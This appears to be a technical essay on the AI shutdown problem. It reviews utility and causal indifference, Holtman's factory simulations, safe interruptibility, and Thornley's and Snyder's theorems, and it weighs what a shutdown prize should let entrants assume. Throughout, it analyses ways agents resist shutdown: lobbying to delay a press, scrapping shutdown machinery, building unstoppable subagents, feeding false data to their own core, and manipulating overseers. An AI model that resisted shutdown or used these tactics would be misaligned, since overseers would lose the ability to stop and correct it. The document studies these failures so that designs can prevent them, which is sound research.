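Russell thinks the paperclip story describes a badly built agent. An assistance-game agent should begin with a weak prior, one that leaves many possible goals open, and narrow them down gradually. While it is unsure, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, for example by assuming that people want a universe of paperclips and differ only about the colour.

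He also questions the option of avoiding shutdown in order to learn. In the off-switch game, "do nothing, keep observing" is a plan like any other. If this plan might do harm, perhaps because the agent is blocking a railway line, the agent cannot be sure that the human would allow it and should ask. If the plan is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem.

Finally, Russell considers a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different. If the agent maximises the second function, people still get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve without help.

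Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to state would then leave the agent with an average goal far from human values. He agrees with Russell that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, so learning them is progress. But a perfect rule would produce an AI people could safely leave in charge, not one they could stop. If the designers had left out a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it.

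According to the blog post, Yudkowsky's argument works if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct, and Russell's works otherwise. Neth's argument that an agent may not be certain to learn our actual preferences supports Yudkowsky's side.

Russell is right that zero probabilities cause much of the problem, as the 1 per cent example shows. But his reply about asking permission assumes that the agent will learn something from a refusal. Carey's faulty agent treats every refusal as a mistake, so it has nothing to gain by asking.

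The 0.1 per cent case is less reassuring than it seems, because Russell measures the difference by how much utility people lose. Carey's faulty formula differs from the correct one by a single sign, yet following it can lose 50 units of utility where no outcome is worth more than 2. A designer can check that a formula looks almost right, but would need to know the true utility function to check how much utility people would lose if an agent maximised that formula.

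Yudkowsky's complaint about a perfect learning rule also matters to a prize. Under either Thornley's conditions or the 2015 desiderata, an agent that resists shutdown fails even if its resistance is good for everyone. Entrants would therefore need to do more than show that their agent ends up with the right goal. An agent with the right goal might still defer to its overseer, who, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, may know some fact that makes the agent's plan disastrous. Clark likewise treats a goal as "settled" only if the agent sees no value in an override as evidence about the goal or as a correction of its errors in pursuing it.

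### Shutdown as a source of information

Elliot Nelson's entry to the AI Alignment Awards contest tries to make shutdown attractive to an uncertain agent. In reinforcement learning, an action can be valuable for the rewards or the information it brings, and Nelson makes shutdown valuable for the information. After the agent shuts down, overseers correct its beliefs about its objective and may then redeploy it, in a limited role if necessary. An agent that expects its corrected successor to do well has a reason to shut down now, and a stronger one if it thinks the overseers' advice reflects knowledge the agent lacks.

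This improves the agent's options in the example with three utility functions. If the agent's corrected successor would score 90, shutdown is worth 90, and the agent resists only if learning the answer itself would lower its score by less than 10. Nelson notes that the agent might accept reduced abilities after redeployment in exchange for better beliefs. But if it is already certain of its reward function, it can gain from shutdown only if its abilities improve.

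Carey's game shows how much the proposal depends on the formula. Suppose the overseers can tell the agent the value of θ and repair its formula if necessary. The working agent expects 1 if it carries on without information and 1.5 if it shuts down first, so it gains 0.5 by shutting down. The faulty agent expects 28 if it carries on. Its repaired successor would take the risky action only when θ is 0, a policy worth only 1.5 by the faulty formula. The faulty agent therefore expects to lose 26.5 by shutting down, so it refuses the repair it needs.

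Nelson lists several limitations. An agent might mislead overseers about whether it has revised its beliefs in order to get redeployed. It might also lose trust in the correction process when it meets new situations. Training examples would be scarce because agents would rarely choose to shut down. Richard Ngo, one of the judges, thought the approach would probably need methods for discovering what a powerful model believes, but praised it as a step towards understanding incentives that survive modification and redeployment.

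If a prize let entrants assume correct starting beliefs, Nelson's proposal would be a serious contender, although the agent might seek a shutdown that nobody requested. Without that assumption, the proposal gives no reason to expect a badly mistaken agent to cooperate.

### Is a correct prior a fair assumption?

A prize should not allow the full assumption that the agent starts with correct beliefs about human goals. The assumption leaves the overseer with a use for the button, but it does badly on two other tests from section 2. It requires the designers to get the whole formula and prior right, and it is most likely to be false when the overseer most needs the button. People want a shutdown button partly because they may have made a mistake in the agent's design, and this assumption rules out mistakes in the part of the design that determines whether the agent obeys the overseer.

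An entrant could fairly make the weaker assumption that the agent gives the overseer's true utility function at least some small stated probability, and then prove how many warnings the agent needs before it stops, given the overseer's error rate. The proof should also cover agents that can avoid shutdown and learn from other sources, since a model without that option doesn't address fully updated deference. The entrant would still have to explain why a prior that real designers can write down would include the true function, or one that the agent could pursue with very little loss to the overseer.

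## May an entry assume a fixed and correct model of the world?

The 2015 model gives the agent a complete and correct world model, an account of how its actions change the world, including the button and the agent itself. This combines four assumptions, and an entry may need only some of them.

| Assumption | Proposals that rely on it | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows how its actions change the world | The 2015 model, Holtman's 2019 simulations | The agent damages its shutdown system without foreseeing it |
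| Its concepts stay the same as it learns | Any design whose reward function refers to parts of the model | The reward function refers to the wrong thing, or to nothing |
| "Button" and "shut down" are named variables in its model | Utility indifference, causal indifference, Holtman's designs | Designers can't specify which event the agent should ignore |
| Its decision procedure lies outside the world it acts on | The 2015 model, much of Holtman's work | The agent neglects its own shutdown code, or learns to tamper with it |

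### Conditioning on a press and intervening on it

Utility indifference and related proposals require the agent to work out what would happen if nobody pressed the button. It can do this by conditioning or by intervening. Conditioning means averaging over only the possible futures in which nobody presses. Intervening means taking a causal model, cutting every influence on the button, setting it to "not pressed" and working out what follows. The two methods give different answers when the agent can turn a press into evidence about something else.

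Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether a road will be open in its second hour. It will deliver 20 parcels in total if the road is open and 10 if it is blocked, and the two are equally likely. The overseer presses the button half the time, at random. By giving up one delivery, the robot can arrange messages that make the overseer press exactly when the road is blocked.

| Plan | Average parcels over futures with no press | Average parcels with the button set to "not pressed" |
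|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 15 | 15 |
| Arrange the messages | 19 | 14 |

A robot that conditions on the button not being pressed will arrange the messages, because that then shows that the road is open. A robot that instead intervenes on the button won't arrange them, because setting the button doesn't clear the road. Utility indifference uses conditioning, which is why the agent in section 3 builds an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails.

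Conditioning also leads to the division by zero described in section 3. Holtman encountered this when he tested the 2015 formula in his simulator, which routinely predicts the button press with certainty. He had to replace the undefined values with zero, and the simulated agent then lobbied people to delay the press. An intervention still has a definite result in such cases.

In the AI Alignment Awards discussion, Holtman blamed the failure of the 2015 approach on its use of a conditional probability where it needed a causal counterfactual. He had earlier partly blamed a model that places the agent's reward function outside the world, a view he no longer fully supports. His newer diagnosis fits the coin problem but doesn't explain the scrapping problem, in which the agent gives up its shutdown part to gain 0.1. The agent isn't arranging any evidence there, and its compensation rises by the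 same amount under either method.

### Causal indifference

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, uses interventions and drops the compensation. The agent considers one hypothetical world in which an intervention sets the button to "pressed" and another in which it sets the button to "not pressed". It then picks the policy that maximises

q × (shutdown utility if "pressed") + (1 − q) × (normal utility if "not pressed").

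The designers fix the weight q in advance. The agent cannot change q, so it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. But it has to do well in both worlds, so it prepares for a press.

The table below applies this rule with q = 0.5 to the scrapping example from section 3, and adds two plans in which the agent builds a helper.

| Plan | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Value under utility indifference | Value under causal indifference |
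|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shutdown part | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Scrap the shutdown part | 10.1 | −50 | 10.1 | −19.95 |
| Build a helper that stops on command | 15 | 2 | 15 | 8.5 |
| Build a helper that doesn't stop | 16 | −50 | 16 | −17 |

The agent builds the helper that doesn't stop if it uses utility indifference, but the one that does if it uses causal indifference. The causally indifferent agent would also keep its shutdown part for any q above about 0.2 per cent, and prefer the obedient helper for any q above about 2 per cent.

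The choice of helper depends on the shutdown function, which here scores a running helper at −50. If the function only checked whether the agent's own motors had stopped, the disobedient helper would score 2 and the agent would build it.

Causal indifference can also make an agent less competent, because it prepares as though the chance of a press were q. Suppose some preparation lowers normal utility by 3 and raises shutdown utility by 4. At q = 0.5, the agent makes the preparation even if it knows the real chance of a press is 0.01. Like Hudson's agent in section 3, it may also prevent a press by accident, for example if its quickest route blocks the overseer's way to the button.

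### Holtman's designs

Holtman kept the compensation but changed how the agent calculates it. In his 2019 example, an agent runs a car factory. Until people press a button, it earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After they press it, each petrol car earns −2. People will press the button after the sixth time step, but the agent can give up one car in ten to lobby them for a delay. Without a correction, the agent lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect, and a strong enough lobbyist delays the press for the whole 25-step simulation.

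At the moment of the press, the corrected agent receives a single payment equal to

(what an agent with the normal function would earn from now on) − (what an agent with the shutdown function would earn from now on).

Both terms start from the actual state of the world when the button is pressed, so the agent never has to condition on the button not being pressed. With this adjustment, the simulated agent didn't lobby at any of the power levels Holtman reports.

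The corrected agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, even when its model correctly predicts a press. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to civil servants who keep granting a subsidy until the day the policy changes. In one simulation, the agent interrupts production just before the press to build petrol-car equipment that it never uses. In another, it skips maintenance on its electric-car equipment, which breaks after the press and leaves it with nothing useful to do. Holtman's remedy is a large penalty whenever the agent loses the ability to do reasonably well after a press, which requires the designers to know which abilities it will need.

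Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, bases the design on this blindness. The agent uses machine learning to build a world model that is deliberately different from the real world. It finds the best action in that model, then performs the same action in reality. Holtman uses this method to construct an emergency stop button, among other things. The agent in such a design doesn't need to plan with a correct model, but the designers must be able to find the button in the model so that they can make the model wrong in exactly the right place.

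#### Conditions C1 to C3

The main proofs of 2019 rely on three conditions:

- **C1**: the agent always chooses an action that is certain to leave its reward function unchanged.
- **C2**: the reward for an outcome doesn't depend on which reward function the agent has.
- **C3**: the rest of the world behaves in the same way whichever reward function the agent has.

C1 restricts the world as well as the agent. It fails if a weasel that nobody can stop chews through the agent's wiring, or if someone offers the agent a large enough bribe. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes its own correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. But too high a penalty makes the agent devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely dangers, such as giant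 meteorites, and makes it easier to blackmail. Holtman thinks any such proof will need some version of C1.

Holtman discovered what C3 prevents when he couldn't finish his proof without it. The payment subtracts what an agent with the shutdown function would earn, so the real agent can increase its payment by making that hypothetical agent do badly. It builds a device that sabotages electric-car production if it detects the shutdown function in the agent's core. The device never goes off, because the real agent has the combined function, which contains the normal and shutdown functions as parts. But the agent now gains from a button press, so it lobbies for an earlier one. The device doesn't have to work, as long as the agent's world model predicts that it would. Holtman's revised formula doesn't need C2 or C3, only a version of C1.

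#### Which desiderata he proves

Holtman claims all five desiderata of 2015, but his support for them varies.

| Desideratum | Support in the 2019 paper |
|---|---|
| Shut down after a press | Theorem, given C1 to C3 |
| No incentive to prevent a press | Physical measures that make interference expensive |
| No incentive to cause a press | The same physical measures |
| Build only obedient subagents and successors | A proof that the agent protects its own shutdown function, plus informal arguments about subagents |
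| Otherwise maximise normal utility | Theorem, given C1 to C3, apart from the penalty for losing abilities |

The physical measures matter because the payment only makes the agent indifferent to a press. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone when interfering with it reduced that step's production by 1 per cent, but pressed or disabled it when interfering raised production by 1 per cent. Carey's objection in section 2 was that a trivial gain could reverse a result in this way.

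Holtman proposes making the stop button hard to interfere with. For example, people at a remote centre could keep sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue, and stop it by withholding them. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key. Holtman also assumes that the normal reward function contains no separate reason to interfere.

The proof about the shutdown function solves part of the scrapping problem. Suppose that after the button is pressed, an intact function would lead to behaviour worth 2 and a corrupted one to behaviour worth −50. Holtman's payment is calculated as if the function were intact, so it stays at 8 even if the function is corrupted. If the agent lets this happen, its total falls from 10 to −42. But if the agent scraps the machinery it needs for shutdown, even an intact function would lead to a poor result, and the payment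 rises to cover the loss, so only the added penalty discourages scrapping.

#### An agent that meets the desiderata and still lobbies

In 2020, Holtman described a case in which the agent lobbies anyway. Instead of a button, people now have a terminal through which they can replace the agent's reward function. The people in the factory example will also react if the agent ignores an update. After the agent makes unwanted petrol cars for three steps, they will conclude that something is broken, attack the factory and disable its petrol-car equipment.

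The real agent obeys updates, so this attack never happens. But to calculate its payment, the agent imagines a version of itself that ignores the update and keeps building petrol cars. People would attack that version, so it would earn less than it would have without the update. The payment therefore no longer covers the whole loss, so the agent lobbies to delay the update.

This happened at medium levels of lobbying power. Weaker agents and the strongest ones didn't lobby. Holtman finds the result for strong agents encouraging, but his simulations suggest a less comforting explanation, which is that the imagined version of a strong agent can also lobby and so hold off the attack. That depends on the details of this factory and may not hold elsewhere.

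Intervening on the button is therefore not enough, because the designers must also specify how people would react if the agent ignored a press. People who understood the design would never expect the agent to do so.

### Agents that have to learn

In 2020, Holtman applied a similar design to an agent that learns its world model from experience. He proved that this agent, from the moment it is switched on, is indifferent to who controls future updates, however bad its predictions are. The proof works because indifference depends on how the agent uses its model to choose, whatever that model is.

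Everything that protects the design still depends on accurate predictions. Holtman imagines an agent that receives a penalty if any object comes close to its computer core. The agent considers painting pink polka dots on a robot and driving the robot into the core's building to inject false production data. It has never seen sensor readings for a spotted robot, and it wrongly predicts only a 0.027 per cent chance per time step of triggering the penalty, so it goes ahead. The tampering destroys the agent's indifference and later blows up the factory, although the theorem remains true of the agent's model throughout.

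#### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, start with an agent that has no world model. It learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, and a human sometimes interrupts it. They worry that the agent will learn to avoid interruptions. For example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it may learn to stay indoors.

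The proposed solution is to override the agent's behaviour during an interruption with a separate policy, such as "stop moving". The agent is safely interruptible if, despite these interruptions, it learns in the long run to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to disable the button.

Whether an agent passes depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate how much reward each action will bring. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will choose the best available action next, so a forced action doesn't distort them. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is forced, so it learns that some places lead to interruptions.

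In one small example, an agent can follow a routine that gives a reward of 0.9 per step forever, or one that gives 1 per step but takes it to a place where people may interrupt it. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's, so the routines are worth 1.8 and 2 if nobody interrupts. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second routine is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the place where people can interrupt the agent. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with an action the agent would have chosen for itself.

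The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often while choosing the action that looks best more and more often. They also assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Nothing in such a world is irreversible, so the agent can't permanently destroy its button and nobody can permanently shut it down.

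Constant interruptions could also stop the agent from exploring. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. One schedule that satisfies their conditions has a failure rate of 1/log(t) at step t, which is about 14 per cent after a thousand steps and 7 per cent after a million. Designers can scale these rates down, and other schedules shrink faster, but the proofs require some chance of failure. An entry that relied on these proofs would not strictly meet the requirement to shut down when told to.

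Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns in any computable deterministic world, though no computer could run such an agent. The guarantee holds only on average over time, and only relative to the best choices available from the agent's current situation, so it doesn't count the damage from earlier irreversible mistakes. They leave open whether the approach extends to all learning algorithms, including those that search directly for a good policy.

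Safe interruptibility does not require a given world model or a named button. It instead assumes that the override mechanism is part of the agent, not part of the world the agent learns about.

### Finding the button after the agent has learned more

A learning agent may change its concepts as well as its predictions, and a reward function that refers to the old concepts may then lose its meaning. Holtman's learning agent avoids this problem because it has a fixed set of labels, each for a type of quantity that some sensor could measure. New evidence changes the probabilities attached to the label "petrol cars built", but not the label itself, so a reward function that refers to it keeps its meaning.

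Suppose the delivery robot has no such restriction. It begins with one variable called "button pressed". Later it learns that a finger pushes the button, a current runs through a wire, and a signal reaches its processor. Its designers must then decide which of these events the old variable referred to, and under causal indifference their choice affects what the robot protects.

If the intervention sets the finger's push, the robot protects the wire, because in the hypothetical world where someone pushes the button, a cut wire would leave the robot running, and the shutdown function would give that a low score. If the intervention sets the signal in the processor, the robot plans as though the signal arrives whatever happens to the wire, so it may use the wire for spare parts. In general, the robot has a reason to protect what comes after the event the intervention sets, but not what comes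 before it.

Holtman draws a similar distinction in his 2020 design. The agent is indifferent to the digital signals inside its core but not to the physical terminal that sends them, so it might dismantle the terminal for parts. He proposes separate measures against this.

An entry could fairly assume that designers can locate one precisely described event in the agent's model when they switch the agent on. It is a much stronger assumption that they can still locate the event after the agent has been learning for years. This stronger assumption is also likely to fail when the agent understands far more about the button than the designers do, a case in which they may badly need the assumption to hold.

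### An agent that is part of the world

Holtman calls the agent's reward function in the simplest models "Platonic" because it lies outside the world. Nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. His 2019 model moves the reward function into the world but leaves the rest of the agent's decision procedure outside. In 2020, he treated the whole computer core as Platonic, then asked what happens when somebody builds it.

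A real core is a machine in a building, and an agent that discovers this may also discover that it can raise its measured reward by feeding the machine false data. Holtman would house the core away from the factory and surround it with five metres of mostly empty space, watched by sensors. He would cap the reward for building cars and make the penalty for entering that space large enough to cancel anything the agent could gain from false data. He warns against a huge penalty, because the agent might then spend all its resources on defending the core, even against people who do not intend to attack it.

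He adds a decoy in case the agent learns to fool the sensors. The same sensors guard a button inside the factory, and the agent earns a high reward if it can press that button without setting them off. Pressing it also shuts the agent down. As with Conitzer's inner sandbox in section 3, the agent should use its dangerous ability on the easy target first.

No theorem shows that five metres is enough. Holtman compares the figure to a bridge designer's safety factor, which engineers choose partly by judgement and revise after accidents. A prize could accept an entry that assumes the agent's core can't be corrupted, but only if the entrant states this as a specification that engineers would have to meet. The assumption isn't a harmless simplification, because disabling the shutdown code is one of the things a shutdown theorem should rule out.

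### What counts as shutting down?

Even an agent with a perfect world model needs a definition of "shut down". In Holtman's 2019 simulations, the factory agent can build a second production line run by a subagent. His agent with the added penalty builds a line that it can stop, because an unstoppable one would keep making petrol cars after someone presses the shutdown button. But if the subagent makes only petrol engines, none of his agents has a built-in incentive to make it stoppable, because the shutdown function counts only finished cars.

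He expects most advanced agents to prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, because their own plans may change. He also suggests that society could make stoppable components cheaper than unstoppable ones. Neither suggestion is a proof, and in 2020 he noted that an agent can win in some competitive situations by creating a subagent that nobody can stop.

A definition of "stop" that covers everything the agent has started would go too far. Holtman imagines an agent that subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines. After someone presses the shutdown button, the agent should presumably stop the subsidy, but it is less clear whether it should disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. He suggests borrowing from property rights, so that "stop" could mean reducing motion and energy use in the parts of the world the agent owns.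 This definition would leave the club alone, but it would also miss a dangerous subagent that the agent had given away.

Another difficulty is that a sudden stop can do harm. Holtman would give the core and its most important equipment enough backup power to finish a safe shutdown if the mains supply fails. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. It should plan its work to limit the harm from the interruption, but a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if no interruption will come. They think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. Causal indifference looks more suitable here, because the agent gives some weight to what happens after the button is pressed.

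Holtman eventually concluded that designers needn't define a safe shutdown in advance. After someone presses the shutdown button, the agent could accept a new goal from authorised people, who would by then know what it was doing and could tell it which subagents to stop and in what order. A safe shutdown is easier to define at that point, but an overseer may not have time to do it in an emergency. An entry based on this idea would still need a default for the period between the button press and the new instructions, and that default would have to be safe whatever task the agent was in the middle of.

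## May an entry assume that the agent maximises expected utility?

A prize could let entrants build an expected-utility maximiser and prove things about it, or it could require every entry to work for an expected-utility maximiser. Allowing the assumption helps Nayebi, Hudson and Holtman, whose proofs concern agents of this kind, and excludes nobody. Requiring it would exclude any agent that is safe because it doesn't maximise expected utility, including the design that Thornley favours.

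John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser if its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- **Completeness**: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity**: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
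- **Independence**: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers.
- **Continuity**: nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else, so a small enough risk of a bad outcome is worth taking for a gain.

Thornley proposes to give up completeness, and Benavoli and colleagues propose to give up continuity.

### Thornley's three theorems

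An entrant can't avoid the difficulty just by saying that the agent isn't an expected-utility maximiser, because Thornley proves his theorems from weaker conditions. He begins with a "shutdown-influencing state", in which an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press.

His first theorem assumes that the agent:

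- ranks two lotteries in the same way whatever other options it has;
- has transitive preferences;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the consequences;
- doesn't care about shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between;
- prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

Such an agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. For example, suppose the delivery robot will deliver 20 parcels if it carries on and 10 if somebody presses the button. It prefers 20, so it picks the action that makes 20 most likely, which is preventing a press. The theorem doesn't require complete preferences, but it doesn't cover cases where the agent has no preference between the two results.

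Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference between a short run and a long one. For such an agent, having no preference means being exactly indifferent, so any slight improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. He imagines an agent that discovers facts and can have a short run or a long one, with zero to five discoveries in each. It prefers more facts to fewer among short runs, and also among long runs. It can therefore be indifferent between a given short run and at most one long run. There are 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

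The third theorem, which also assumes complete preferences, shows why we can't rely on the effort of interfering with the button to deter a patient agent. A useful fact-finder should prefer discovering nothing now and 101 facts later to discovering 50 facts now and nothing later. Suppose it also regards being shut down as no better or worse than staying on and discovering nothing. Then it would rather discover nothing now and stay on for the 101 facts than discover 50 facts now and be shut down, so it would give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. Similarly, an agent that prefers shutdown to carrying on will make sacrifices to get the button pressed. In both cases, a more patient agent will sacrifice more. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, so designers face a trade-off between making an agent useful and keeping it from interfering with the button.

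Thornley uses the theorems to look for solutions. To be sure that an agent won't manipulate its button, designers must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. An agent that doesn't think one step ahead, or doesn't prefer better chances, would hardly be useful, so those conditions are poor candidates. He sees more promise in giving up completeness, patience or the condition that other available options don't matter. He thinks utility indifference gives up the last of these, because its compensation varies with the situation. Hudson's method from section 3 gives up patience entirely, but keeps the agent useful by building a long-run prediction into each reward.

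Designers could also make the agent dislike manipulating the button, but Thornley doubts that training could provide enough assurance of this. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid that one method without learning to avoid threats, decoy buttons or misleading arguments. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity to manipulate the button.

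### What a request to stop can change

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference about eating doesn't by itself predict what he does after a command. Thorstad therefore extends Thornley's model with an earlier step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down.

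A request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the robot normally expects 20 parcels from carrying on and 10 from stopping. If an urgent request convinces it that carrying on has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident worth −1,000, the expected value of carrying on falls to 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −0.4, so the robot prefers to stop. A request also changes the histories that the agent compares. An agent that cares about respecting people may be indifferent to touching the button in general but object to touching it after someone has told it to shut down.

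Neither change contradicts the theorem. In the accident example, the theorem implies that the robot will now try to cause a press. Thorstad's version of the problem permits this, but Thornley's doesn't. An agent that objects to disobedience violates the condition that it not care whether it has manipulated the button.

Thorstad's objection needs a further assumption about what the agent values. The robot changes its mind only if its utility function counts accidents. If it counts only parcels, the robot learns from the request that someone is likely to press the button, but has no reason to want it pressed. Thorstad thinks his opponents must show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic warning. That is reasonable if the question is whether the theorem shows that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, but in a shutdown prize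 the burden of proof is on the entrant. An entrant who relied on Thorstad's argument would have to prove that the agent cares enough about what people want and that the request gives it the right information. The faulty agent in section 5 fails the second condition because it treats every warning as a slip.

### Four options that form a cycle

Snyder's prize-winning entry, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, shows that two attractive conditions conflict:

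- **Sane pure bets**: if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference**: if one action gives higher expected utility than another when somebody presses the button, and also when nobody does, the agent prefers it.

Sane pure bets requires the agent to be competent when its choice doesn't affect the button. Under weak indifference, the agent may not give up utility merely to change the odds that the button is pressed. The following four options, which have the same structure as Snyder's example, show the conflict.

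| Option | Probability of a press | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 9 | 6 | 6.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 8 | 5 | 7.7 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |

A and B make a press equally likely, and A has the higher expected utility, so sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer A to B. B is better than C whether or not anyone presses the button, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer B to C. C and D make a press equally likely, so sane pure bets requires it to prefer C to D. D is better than A in both cases, so weak indifference requires it to prefer D to A, which completes a cycle.

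Snyder proves that designers can construct such a case for any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes. Requiring exact indifference doesn't help, because combined with sane pure bets and transitive preferences it implies weak indifference. Suppose the agent is indifferent between any two actions that have the same utility in the pressed case and the same utility in the unpressed case. To compare two actions, Snyder imagines a third with the utilities of the better one and the press probability of the worse one. The agent is indifferent between the third action and the better one, and sane pure bets makes it prefer the third to the worse one. Because its preferences are transitive, it must then prefer the better action to the worse one, as weak indifference requires.

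Each of the main designs therefore gives up at least one condition. The table below applies these designs to the four options, assuming that a press carries no other information and that each agent uses the utilities shown.

| Design | Favourite option | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected-utility maximisers, including value learners and Nayebi's agent | C | Weak indifference |
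| Shutdown-seeking AI that uses its task to break ties | C | Weak indifference |
| Utility indifference, Holtman's 2019 design, Hudson's transformation | D | Sane pure bets |
| Causal indifference with equal weights | B | Sane pure bets |
| Thornley's design with equal weights | B | Sane pure bets |

Utility indifference chooses D, although D does badly in the likelier case, because it plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

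Readers of Snyder's proof disagreed about which condition designers should keep. One argued against sane pure bets with the example of an AI meant to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies or release a virus that boosts intelligence and also makes people love the AI. Both plans might carry almost no risk that the shutdown button is pressed, and the virus works sooner, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets would prefer the virus. Another reader thought an agent should want shutdown whenever its users do, rather than be indifferent to it. A third replied that an agent that wants both to obey its users and to keep running has a reason to influence what they ask for.

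The virus example is a strong reason not to make sane pure bets a requirement of the prize. The virus keeps the probability of a press low by changing the people who would press the button, and Snyder's condition doesn't distinguish this from an agent keeping it low by behaving well. Snyder suggests looking for designs that break one of the conditions in clear and limited ways, so that their bad choices stay within known bounds.

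### Preferences with gaps

According to *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, the behaviour that designers want implies that the agent's revealed preferences, those inferred from its choices, are incomplete. Suppose the robot won't spend anything to change whether somebody presses the button, and this stays true if we add a parcel to what it would deliver by carrying on. If it had been indifferent, the extra parcel would have made it prefer to carry on. Its choices instead reveal a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better or worse.

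Thornley proposes building agents with such gaps. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent has many preferences between trajectories in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between trajectories in which it shuts down at different times. A POST robot prefers 20 parcels in two hours to 18 in two hours, but it has no preference between 10 parcels in one hour and 20, or even 2,000, in two. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

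An agent that chooses at random between long and short lives might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley's answer has three steps:

1. A competent agent never gives any length of life a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could then change its mind. Both resisting and allowing shutdown therefore leave some chance of every length, and differ only in how likely each length is.
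2. The agent has no preference between lotteries whose possible lengths don't overlap. This follows from POST and some further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet.
3. A competent agent doesn't pay to shift probability between things it has no preference between. Someone who likes all the prizes in a free raffle equally won't bribe the organiser to make one of them more likely.

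The result is "neutrality". If one option is at least as good as another for every length of life, and better for some length, the agent reliably chooses it, regardless of how the two options affect the probability of each length. The jamming example in section 1 illustrates this.

| Plan | Parcels if shut down after one hour | Parcels if it works for two hours | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
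| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Jam the button | 8 | 18 | 17 |

An expected-utility maximiser that counts parcels jams the button. A neutral robot leaves it alone, because jamming loses two parcels for either length.

Neutrality therefore protects the button only if the agent must use up resources to interfere with it. If jamming the button took none, the agent would have no preference and might jam it by chance. Thornley thinks resistance nearly always uses up some time, energy or computing power. He accepts that a neutral agent might build a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the best site, and suggests having several ways to shut the agent down.

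#### Making a neutral agent useful

Neutrality doesn't cover an option that is better for one length and worse for another. Suppose the robot could spend part of its first hour on maintenance, delivering 8 parcels if it is shut down early and 25 if it isn't. Thornley extends the rule to such cases by having the agent add up its expected utilities for each length, ignoring how likely each length is. With both lengths on the same scale, maintenance is worth 8 + 25 = 33 and ordinary work is worth 10 + 20 = 30, so the robot does the maintenance. It acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. Designers can set the relative scales for different lengths, much as they set the weight q in causal indifference.

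Causal indifference sets the button by an intervention, whereas Thornley's agent conditions on how long it runs before shutdown. This conditioning makes the agent vulnerable to the road problem in section 6, where the robot could give up one delivery to arrange messages that make the overseer press the button exactly when the road is blocked.

| Plan | Average parcels if pressed | Average parcels if not pressed | Sum |
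|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Arrange the messages | 9 | 19 | 28 |

Plain neutrality doesn't determine what the robot does in this case. The extended rule with equal scales makes the robot manipulate the overseer, because a longer life is now evidence that the road is open.

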